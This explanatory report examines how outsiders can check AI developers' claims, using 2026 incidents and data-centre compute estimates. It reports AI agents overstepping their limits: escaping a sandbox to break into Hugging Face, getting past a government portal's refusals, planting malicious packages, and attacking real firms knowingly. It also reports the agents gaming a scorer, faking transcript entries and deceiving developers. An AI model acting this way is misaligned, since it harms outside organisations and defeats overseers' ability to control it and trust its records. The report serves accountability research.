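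In 29.2 per cent of AISI's test runs, GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives 6.3 per cent for Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5, which AISI tested in fewer runs. Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. AISI then tightened the instructions to restrict the test to local systems that it named, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

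Astra often asked for permission before acting, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Astra would have ranked first on a test that measured only whether models ask for permission.

AISI's result and OpenAI's figures can both be right, because the two organisations put the models in different situations, and a model can respect limits in one and ignore them in another. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a note to the system card saying that an absence of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable across settings. AISI's test shows why that note matters, because the general claim that Astra stays in scope better than Sol fails in at least one kind of situation.

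The 29.2 per cent is not an estimate of how often Astra would attack someone in ordinary use, because OpenAI's normal safeguards are designed to block such attacks and AISI chose scenarios that resembled past incidents. AISI considers the main limitation to be that the models may have noticed they were in a simulation. This could bias the result either way, since a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, or may attack more readily if it believes nothing around it is real.

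Few people can repeat AISI's test to settle the matter, because, as Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* noted, the versions of Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 that AISI used in July were not commercially available. The public therefore has to trust AISI for this result, much as it has to trust OpenAI for the other. AISI does not sell the model, which is a good reason to give its result more weight, but AISI depends on developers for access to models.

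### Why abilities are easier to confirm than good behaviour

AISI's later test of Astra's hacking ability produced much clearer evidence. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break through. The models started with a connection to the network but no passwords, and had to recover a scrambled form of the administrator's password for the systems that held the company's research.

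In December 2026, AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had both solved a cybersecurity simulation. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. Sol failed every time. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168.

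This result supports OpenAI's decision in September to rate Astra Critical for cybersecurity, though the test was easier than AISI had intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that an error in the router's settings let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI had also switched off a Windows security feature, and no human defenders were watching the network. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports OpenAI's reply that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model has stricter safeguards. Those safeguards reduce the risk from the public version, but they are not evidence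 against the underlying model's capabilities.

A few successes are strong evidence that a model has an ability. If it succeeds in 12 runs out of 12, its true success rate in that test is at least 78 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. But the same calculation for a model that behaves well in 12 runs out of 12 shows only that it misbehaves in at most 22 per cent of such runs. A tester would need about 3,000 runs without a failure to lower that limit to one in 1,000. At $168 each, those runs would cost about $500,000, and the result would apply only to situations like the ones in the test.

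Differences between harnesses also matter less for claims about what a model is able to do, because the highest valid score can be taken as a minimum for its ability. OpenAI and AISI both treat their own results this way. Scores for good behaviour are harder to combine. Astra's perfect result in OpenAI's test does not cancel out the attacks in AISI's test, and a third tester might find a situation in which Astra behaves even worse.

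Seth and Sankarapu's objection to claims that a model lacks an ability applies to re-tests too. Sol never solved Zero Energy, but that may not mean it can't. It also seemed unable to get past the first level of one ARC-AGI-3 game until OpenAI changed two settings.

Even an improvement in a model's behaviour can be hard to interpret. Sol's cheating and other misconduct partly reassured METR, because the model did it openly and OpenAI detected and reported it. METR says it could become more concerned if future models show much less misconduct, because they may have learned to evade detection.

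## Records held by the organisations AI agents broke into in 2026

An outsider who re-tests a model has to choose what to look for, and often needs the developer's help. But if an AI agent (a model that works through a task using software tools) breaks into another organisation's computers, that organisation may end up with a record of the event without having set out to collect one. This is the closest event in AI development to a reactor scram, because some of the evidence is on machines the developer does not own. The comparison is imperfect because a break-in means that the developer's controls have failed, whereas a scram is a safety system working as intended. A break-in can also go unnoticed for months, while a grid operator can hardly miss the loss of 1,200 megawatts.

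### How OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security holes in software. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to keep them off the internet. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. They escaped the sandbox and, between 11 and 13 July, took control of parts of the system that runs Hugging Face's live service.

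Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that the company's monitoring software connected several suspicious signals. Staff then shut the intruder out, replaced the stolen credentials (passwords and access keys) and informed the police. They had a log of more than 17,000 events, which showed that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack, but they did not know which model the agents ran on.

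Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but the log was full of attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then used GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own computers. The analysis took hours, and Hugging Face estimates that it would usually take days.

OpenAI had received several warnings by then, according to its technical report of 26 August. In late May, an internal team saw an agent reaching the internet without permission and using an improvised message board where agents left notes for each other. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm that staff traced to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. A second alarm on 5 July led staff to discover that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory,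 the server that supplied software to the sandbox. OpenAI took the server offline, repaired it and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the report that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

Nearly all the evidence of these warnings was in OpenAI's own files, and the public knows about them because OpenAI chose to publish them. But on 6 July, OpenAI reported the security hole in Artifactory to JFrog, the company that makes the software. JFrog should therefore have a dated message showing that OpenAI knew about that hole before the attack on Hugging Face, although the agents later escaped through a different one.

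The day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, another alarm led OpenAI to investigate its agents' activity on its own network, but it did not yet connect this activity with Hugging Face. The next day, its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment when OpenAI realised that it was responsible. OpenAI announced its responsibility on 21 July.

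Identifying who was behind the attack therefore depended on comparing two companies' records. Hugging Face could prove the break-in on its own, but on 16 July it still could not say whose agents were involved. The server name might eventually have led it, or the police, to OpenAI. A developer in OpenAI's position, if tempted to stay silent, would have had to consider that the victim might already have such a clue.

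### Which facts came from whose records

Hugging Face later published a detailed timeline of the attack. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its summary, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Much of the detail came from a computer that belonged to neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face. The agents had taken over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet, and used it as a base. While stopping the attack, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from that base and matched them with its own. It was lucky to find those logs, and its timeline would have been less detailed without them.

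These records are good evidence of what happened on Hugging Face's machines. They show, for example, that the agents accessed only five datasets of customer content, which appeared to be connected with tests of hacking ability. OpenAI also reported that agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's server processes and downloaded four private collections of code. If OpenAI had understated these numbers, Hugging Face could have contradicted it.

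But Hugging Face could not see how many agents were involved or what they were trying to achieve. Its timeline refers to "the agent" and suggests that it wanted to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI had the transcripts, which record each agent's actions and chain of thought. Outside investigators who read them counted about 700 agents in the attack and concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face has since toned down its wording about the solutions.

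The agents' motive matters for safety because stealing answers spoils one test, while agents that study how to deceive a scorer could use the same skill in a test of whether they behave well. Only the developer's records contained evidence of the motive, so the victim's records were weakest on the question most directly about the models themselves.

### What METR could see and what it could not confirm

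The outside investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on their six days of work at OpenAI's offices, for which they took no payment. The work was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, where roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

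OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions about the agents' behaviour. The agreement left out whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the break-in had gone and how well OpenAI had responded. The investigators could not run the research model that did most of the damage, and they had to ask for data from OpenAI's systems because they could not take it themselves.

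OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, except for a general description of the scope and terms. According to the report, OpenAI made no important cuts beyond those marked in the text. One marked cut concerns how the research model was trained and used. Marking cuts is more informative than leaving readers to guess about them. Still, a commenter on the LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected that OpenAI was taking credit for an independent investigation while imposing very restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have full editorial independence and the kind of access that US transport accident investigators get.

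To test whether OpenAI had given them a complete set of transcripts, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's relevant activity. This check would reveal transcripts that OpenAI had left out by mistake or removed clumsily, but not activity missing from both the transcripts and the board's records, and OpenAI had supplied both. NRC inspectors had the same problem when they compared a licensee's figures with its logs.

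The agents had also tampered with the evidence. At least 96 transcripts contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but had run another. The reasoning in the transcripts suggests that agents wanted to fool the automatic scorer and were not thinking about human readers. The fakes the investigators found were all small, obvious experiments, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

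The investigators had far too much material to read by hand, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. They found errors in its work and expected that others remained. Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them about what the agents did.

Faked transcripts are a good reason to consult a victim's logs, because Hugging Face's servers could have logged any command an agent ran on them, whatever the transcript showed. But Wijk and colleagues relied mainly on the transcripts and the message board, so their evidence was less independent than their investigation. According to OpenAI (2026), the security firm CrowdStrike helped check OpenAI's understanding of what the models had done on both companies' networks, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI.

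A break-in can damage the victim's own record of it. The agents gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's system, and an intruder with that much control can often delete or change logs, though neither company has reported that this happened here. The grid operator's meter doesn't have this weakness, because a reactor cannot alter it by shutting down.

### Why the other victims heard so late

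Hugging Face's discovery prompted searches at other companies. Anthropic began reviewing its own hacking tests two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility. OpenAI widened its review of its models' behaviour and found a break-in at an Australian government website. The table compares the Hugging Face attack with these and two further cases.

| Incident | Date of event | First known to have noticed | Delay | Outside parties likely to hold records |
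|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | At most 5 days to detection, 9 to attribution | Hugging Face, Modal's customer, a storage service |
| OpenAI agent at the Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, in August | 84 days until the government was told | Services Australia |
| Anthropic models at three organisations | From April | Anthropic, on 24 July | At least 88 days until the victims were told, for the earliest case | The three organisations, the testing partner, a software registry |
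| Google's Gemini at three companies | May | Not established | Three to five months until Google's public confirmation | The three companies |
| Models tested by the UK's AISI | July | AISI | Not established | Owners of the systems reached |

The Medicare portal publishes statistics on Australia's public health insurance. On 18 June, the portal refused some information to an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine, and the agent found a way round the refusal. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agent obtained aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that there was no sign of access to patient records. The government considered the harm minor but the access unacceptable.

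The portal's refusals show that its defences reacted, but nobody in the government noticed that the agent then got past them. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the inquiry would examine why and complained about how long OpenAI had taken to report the incident.

The 84 days include the time OpenAI took to discover the access and the time it then took to report it. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports the government's view that OpenAI learned of the access in August. If so, OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to discover it, then between 10 and 40 more to tell the government on 10 September. It sent the message to a general inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The government may also have been slow, as Information Age's *Inside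 OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later reported that emails and texts revealed delays in Canberra.

Late notice can also lead to lost evidence, because organisations often delete routine logs after a while. If the portal kept its logs for only 60 days, it would have deleted the entries for 18 June on 17 August, 24 days before OpenAI's message arrived. Investigators would then have to rely on OpenAI's account of what its agent had taken.

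Anthropic told its victims much sooner after discovering the incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, found all three incidents the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. But the earliest incidents dated from April, so at least one victim waited longer to be told than the Australian government had. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

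Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about the set-up and left a path to the internet open, so the models reached it without breaking out of a sandbox. According to the prompt, the models had no internet access and were in a simulation. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as a fictional target. It eventually recognised that the company was real and continued anyway. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

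In the remaining incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed and ran it. PyPI's automatic defences removed the package after about an hour, so an outsider did react at the time. As far as is known, nobody at PyPI suspected that the package came from an AI company's test.

Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems during a test in May. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a report in Ukrainian, describes this as the first known case in which an AI left a controlled test and entered real systems, but Anthropic's earliest incidents happened a month before the Gemini test. Developers are usually the first to know about such incidents, so the known order of events depends on when each developer looks and what it decides to publish.

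AISI had a similar failure. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, which occurred in 10 of 122 test runs. An outside tester can therefore cause an incident as well as report it. The owners of the systems that AISI's agents reached can claim the same independence from AISI as Hugging Face can from OpenAI.

### What is missing when nobody notices

Of the four victims whose awareness is known, only Hugging Face detected the break-in on its own. Services Australia and the two organisations that Anthropic reached did not. The sample is tiny and probably unrepresentative. Hugging Face faced hundreds of agents over several days, which is much easier to notice than one agent fetching a few files. It is also a technology company that uses AI tools to monitor for attacks.

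If developers and victims search for incidents separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many incidents both missed. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking some and checking what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose a developer's review finds 12 break-ins in a year, and victims independently report five, three of which the developer also found. The developer therefore found 60 per cent of the break-ins that victims reported. If it found the same share of all break-ins, the total would be 12 ÷ 0.6, or 20. Together, the developer and the victims identified 14 different incidents, so about six would remain undiscovered.

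This estimate is likely to be too low, because both sides find conspicuous attacks more easily, so those attacks appear on both lists more often. The method also requires victims to search without a tip from the developer. Once Anthropic has told an organisation where to look, a match in that organisation's logs confirms Anthropic's report but can't be used to estimate how many other incidents Anthropic missed. The few cases from 2026 don't support such a calculation, but they give developers and regulators a reason to keep a separate record of what victims noticed for themselves.

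### Could confirmed break-ins serve as an indicator?

A regulator or industry group could ask developers to report each quarter how many confirmed unauthorised actions their agents took on outside systems. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and has documented 44 cases of agent misbehaviour. METR's collection is broader than this indicator because it includes agents that faked results, and a faked result may leave no record outside the developer.

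A developer's count of break-ins by its AI agents would have better outside support than most figures in a system card. If the developer left out a break-in that the victim had confirmed and traced, the victim could expose the omission, much as anyone can check a licensee's scram count against public event reports. However, the count is only a minimum, because it can miss break-ins that nobody detected or traced. A report of zero might mean that the agents broke into nothing, that nobody looked, or that the victims did not notice.

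The owners' logs can confirm what the agents did, but deciding which actions to count would require rules written as carefully as those for scrams. The Hugging Face attack could count as one incident, as 700 agents or as 17,600 actions. Anthropic's research model scanned about 9,000 other targets before breaking into one company, and a strict rule might count every scan. OpenAI's agents used login details they had found in public to enter four accounts on other services, and they only read two of those accounts. The rules would also have to cover the agents' use of public screenshot and text-sharing sites, which didn't involve breaking into anyone's account.

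The figures would also need correcting long after each quarter ended. On 28 July, OpenAI said that its review had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face attack. The Medicare break-in had happened almost six weeks earlier, but according to the government, OpenAI did not yet know about it. An honest count for the second quarter, submitted in July, would have omitted it. Dubach points out that a dated correction preserves what a company knew and when, and that the harm comes from changing a claim silently.

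A simple count of incidents would penalise developers that search carefully. Anthropic found its incidents because it reviewed 141,006 runs, and a rival that reviewed none would have had nothing to report. An AI indicator could consider who noticed each incident first, as the NRC's rule for white findings does. A developer that keeps learning of break-ins from the victims is supervising its agents poorly, even if the total is small.

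The delay before a victim is told may be the easier number to verify. In the Medicare case, the portal's log, if it still exists, should give the date of access, and the inbox gives the date of the message. Services Australia holds both records, and OpenAI cannot alter them. Evidence of when someone at OpenAI first understood what had happened is mostly in OpenAI's files. The 72-hour rule for unplanned power changes at reactors has the same weakness.

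Comparing developers, or tracking one over time, also requires a rate rather than a count. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 are about one in 23,500. AISI's 10 out of 122 are 8.2 per cent, a rate nearly 2,000 times as high. Anthropic divided by every run in its review that could have reached the internet, while AISI's figure covers a much smaller set of tests. Anthropic also counted runs that gained unauthorised access to an organisation's systems, while AISI's "unsanctioned actions" may include less serious conduct. Because of these differences, the gap between the rates does not measure how careless each organisation was or how dangerous the models it tested were.

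The small number of incidents also makes their rate uncertain. Four of Anthropic's six runs hit the same company, so it is safer to treat the total as three incidents. If incidents occur independently, three in 141,006 runs gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.4 to 6 per 100,000 runs. A rise from three incidents to six the following year could easily be due to chance.

Outsiders can establish a minimum for a reactor's critical hours but not for the number of agent runs, because almost none of the runs touch a victim's systems. A developer with three incidents in 100,000 runs could add 200,000 short, harmless runs to the total and cut its reported incident rate to a third without preventing any break-ins.

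## Data centres, chips and electricity as evidence

Even a test that involves no one else's systems uses chips and electricity, which a developer usually buys from other companies. Those companies' records reveal little about any single test, but they can show roughly how much computation the developer was able to do. Outsiders can estimate this better than almost anything else about how a model is made.

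AI researchers measure compute, the amount of arithmetic that computers do, in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step such as an addition. Developers do most of this arithmetic in data centres, on thousands of specialised chips such as Nvidia's H100.

### Who holds a record of a data centre

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which the operator has to remove from the building. The cooling equipment usually stands on the roof or beside the walls, so it is more public than other traces of a data centre. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* points out that chillers of the size required are hard to hide.

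| Trace | Who has a record besides the developer | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and cooling equipment | Satellite companies, anyone who flies over | How much heat the site can remove | Whether the chips are installed and running |
| Electricity from the grid | The utility | Power drawn over time | What the chips calculated |
| Generators on site | Air-quality regulators, anyone with a thermal camera | Capacity, and roughly which units are hot | Average output |
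| Chip shipments | Chip makers, server builders, customs offices | How many chips a buyer received | Where they went next and what they did |
| Cloud bills | The cloud company, if the developer rents | Chip time the customer paid for | What the customer ran |
| Training logs | Usually nobody | The length and purpose of each run | Whether the log is complete |

A cloud bill is like the toll operator's database in the delivery van example, because the customer will dispute charges for chips it didn't use. But the cloud company has to keep its customer's bill confidential, so the public rarely sees it. A developer that owns its data centre doesn't receive a cloud bill at all.

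Data centres can also get electricity without an outside body recording it. According to Cleanview, a document from the local utility listed a grid supply of 150 megawatts in May 2025 for Colossus 1, the first Memphis data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI. Colossus 2, the company's newer site in the city, gets power from gas turbines at a former power plant across the state line. That power does not pass through a utility's meter, so no grid operator has a record like the one that shows a reactor shutting down.

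### From cooling fans to megawatts

Epoch AI, the research organisation behind FrontierMath, estimates the power of large AI sites from public evidence. According to its *Methodology*, researchers first find a site through news reports, permits or social media, then search satellite images for a building with cooling units, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation. They compare images over time to date the construction. In the sharpest images, they count the cooling units and the fans on each.

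They then estimate how much heat each unit can remove, using a statistical model built from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. This leads to the IT power, which is the power available to the computing equipment:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. To get the facility's total power, Epoch multiplies IT power by 1.2 for very large operators such as Google and by 1.4 for most others.

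Epoch counted seven cooling towers at a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and used its model to estimate 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit stated that the towers could handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

Permits can also be used to estimate a site's power capacity. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so an operator normally needs an air-quality permit that lists their number and size. Many operators install enough generators to run the whole site, though this is becoming less common at the largest AI sites. If Epoch knows how many chips a site has, it multiplies that number by the server power per chip and adds 14 per cent for other computing equipment. It trusts this method more than counting fans, but the chip numbers are harder to get.

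Epoch estimates that about 80 per cent of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its cooling model gave between 77 and 118 per cent of the available reference figures, such as those based on chip numbers. However, Epoch had adjusted the model using the same reference data, which makes this agreement a weaker test of the model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that Epoch publishes its method but not detailed guidance on reading the images. Misreading them can cause large errors. Epoch once mistook one type of cooling for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Some Amazon data centres have no obvious cooling visible from above.

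### Where the 946 megawatts come from

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the site's IT power at 946 megawatts as of June 2026. Epoch took the main figures from the owner's own numbers, in a filing by the parent company, SpaceX, for its public share sale. The filing describes a first cluster of about 110,000 chips and 210 megawatts, a second of the same size with 220 megawatts, and an expansion of at least 220,000 chips and over 400 megawatts. Epoch interprets these megawatt figures as the power of the chips' servers. They add up to about 830 megawatts, and the 14 per cent allowance brings the total to 946.

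Epoch used the images as a check, calculating that the visible cooling could support about 850 megawatts of IT power and the turbines about 900. Neither estimate relies on the filing, and both are within about 10 per cent of 946, so the company's figures are plausible. The check matters because a company selling shares would probably rather overstate its computing power than understate it.

With Epoch's usual error range, the true figure could be from 676 to 1,324 megawatts. In September, Epoch ranked Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation. By November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* placed it second, behind a 1,037-megawatt site in New Carlisle that Amazon runs for Anthropic. The gap is small enough that the order could easily be wrong. Epoch also estimates that it tracks only 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a likely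 range of 30 to 79 per cent.

An estimate this rough can still expose a large exaggeration. On 17 January 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2 was running as the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world". Epoch replied two days later that the site did not have enough cooling to run 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at full power, even in winter. ITC.ua's Russian-language report *Илон Маск снова преувеличил* put the cooling at about 350 megawatts. The filing implies about 1.9 kilowatts per chip, so 550,000 chips would need about 1,050 megawatts, three times what the cooling could handle. Epoch now thinks only the first cluster was running that month, with 239 megawatts of IT power.

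Satellite images cannot explain smaller discrepancies. Musk said in September that the site had 550,000 chips working, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute* (2026), while Epoch's June estimate implies at least 440,000. The company may have added chips over the summer, or one of the numbers may be wrong.

Cooling equipment gives a maximum for how much computing the chips at one site can do, whereas the toll cameras in the van example gave a minimum mileage. It can therefore expose a developer that overstates its computing. A developer trying to avoid a safety rule would usually understate its computing, and could say that a large site was half empty or that a customer was using it.

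### Thermal images of the Memphis turbines

The 2025 dispute over Colossus 1 was about whether xAI had understated the number of gas turbines at the site, which supplied part of its power. In January, xAI applied for a permit to run 15 turbines. In April, the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), an advocacy group, published aerial photographs that showed 35.

Paul Young, the mayor of Memphis, said of xAI's gas turbines, "There are 35, but there are only 15 that are on", and added that the rest were in storage (Kerr, 2025, *USA: xAI allegedly pollutes Memphis with over 30 methane gas turbines*). According to SELC's *Resistance to Elon Musk’s xAI facility in South Memphis gets stronger*, Young claimed that xAI had given him the figure. SELC then had the site photographed again with a thermal camera, which showed 33 of the 35 turbines giving off significant heat.

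SELC opposed the permit and later represented the civil rights group NAACP in a lawsuit against xAI, so it had a motive to find as many working turbines as possible. That could have affected when it flew and which images it published, but it is unlikely to explain 33 hot turbines in one flight. The images show a single moment some days after the mayor spoke, and a turbine stays hot for a while after it stops. But a turbine in storage should be cold, so at least 18 of the hot ones do not fit his account. The images are strong evidence that xAI was using many more than 15 turbines, but weaker evidence of how many ran on an average day.

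xAI did not answer Kerr's questions, so its side of the story is mostly second-hand. In June, it stated that the turbines complied with all applicable laws, according to Sainz (2025), in *Elon Musk is spending billions on an enormous supercomputer facility in Memphis*. Officials had cited an exemption that let turbines run for up to 364 days without a permit. A lawyer for SELC replied that no such exemption existed for turbines, and that more than 364 days had passed anyway. The thermal images could not settle that question.

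The county granted the permit for 15 turbines on 2 July. Ars Technica's *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines* reported that xAI would have to record every start and shutdown, and that SELC's images from the day before showed 24 turbines on site. The county's record of the permitted turbines therefore comes from xAI itself. SELC's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI* says the company removed all its unpermitted turbines from the site after SELC threatened to sue in June.

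A similar dispute followed over the turbines for Colossus 2, in Southaven, Mississippi. The NAACP alleges in its lawsuit that at least 27 turbines, totalling at least 495 megawatts of capacity, were there on 7 April 2026. Epoch estimated the data centre's IT power at 490 megawatts the day before, and cooling would have needed additional power. If both figures are about right, either the site had more generating capacity than the plaintiffs could count or the chips were running below full power.

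The public later learned of a larger number of turbines from a regulator's files. A consultant working for xAI had emailed turbine numbers to Mississippi officials, and somebody obtained the emails through a public records request. The Next Web's *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* reported the total in July 2026. xAI could not withdraw the emails once the consultant had sent them. According to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026), a federal judge allowed the lawsuit to proceed on 30 October. She rejected xAI's argument that the turbines were exempt as mobile equipment but did not rule on how many there were.

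### How much training 946 megawatts allows

Some laws apply to a model only if its training used more than a certain amount of compute, so it helps to convert a site's power into training time. Suppose that Colossus 2 uses all of its 946 megawatts for H100-class chips, and that each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the other equipment. The site then has

946,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW = about 676,000 chips

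Suppose also that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, about a fifth of the H100's maximum in the 8-bit arithmetic that Epoch uses for its comparisons. The chips together would perform 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in EU law, would take about 10 hours, and a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 21 days.

The site actually has newer chips, which do more work per kilowatt. Epoch estimates that their combined performance equals that of 1,112,000 H100s, which would shorten the two runs to about 6 hours and 13 days. The uncertainty in the power estimate matters about as much. The 21-day figure would fall to 15 days if the site has 1.4 times more power than Epoch thinks, and rise to 30 if it has 1.4 times less.

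An outsider can use these numbers to test a claim about scale. If a developer said it had trained a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a month at a single 30-megawatt site, the claim would be false, because the training would take nearly two years under the same assumptions.

Showing that a developer stayed below a threshold is much harder. Epoch lists five high-resolution images of Colossus 2, and a 10-hour run could easily start and finish between two of them. Even continuous images would show the site's capacity but not its actual use. About 800 chips running for a year also reach 10²⁵ FLOP, but they need only 1.1 megawatts, and Epoch generally tracks sites of about 100 megawatts or more.

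A site's total power also doesn't show who used it or what for. Epoch lists Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and xAI itself, now called SpaceXAI, as users of Colossus 2. The chips might be training a new model for one of them and answering customers' questions for another. SpaceXAI's bills to the other two should show how much chip time each bought, but Epoch notes that such arrangements are often secret.

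Even a perfect measurement of training compute would not show how a model behaves, just as the power used in a safety test does not show whether the model refused. Compute is also an imperfect guide to a model's abilities. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than the older and less capable GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused more on the later stages of training a smaller model. OpenAI applied its safeguards for High biological capability to GPT-5 but not to GPT-4.5, so a regulator who ranked the two by compute would have put them in the wrong order.

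### Laws that depend on a developer's compute figure

The EU's AI Act nevertheless uses compute to decide which models to examine first. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model for serious risks and reporting serious incidents, unless it persuades the Commission that the model does not pose such risks.

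The developer calculates the figure from its own files. The Commission's guidelines allow a calculation based on the number of chips, their speed, how long they ran and how fully the developer used them, or one based on the size of the model and the amount of training data. The guidelines allow an error of 30 per cent, so a developer whose model used 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could report 0.95 × 10²⁵ in good faith and stay below the threshold. This tolerance hardly matters for the largest developers, whose models are far above the threshold.

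Developers must also document the energy used to train a model, but this figure is not always an independent check on the compute figure. A developer that doesn't know the energy used may estimate it from the compute, so any error in the compute figure carries over to the energy estimate.

The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and fine a developer that gives it false information. It can therefore check compute figures, but the Act does not require it to do so routinely or to compare them with chip sales, electricity meter readings or cloud bills. NRC inspectors had to check reactor indicators routinely until July 2026.

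US rules require less disclosure. A 2023 executive order required developers to tell the federal government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53 applies to developers whose training runs exceed the same threshold, but it does not require them to publish how much compute they used.

### Ways to link chips to a particular training run

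To check a compute figure properly, a regulator would need to know what the chips did as well as how many there were. Scher and Thiergart (2024) reviewed ways of doing this in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They were considering governments that might try hard to cheat on a treaty, a more demanding case than a company reporting to a regulator.

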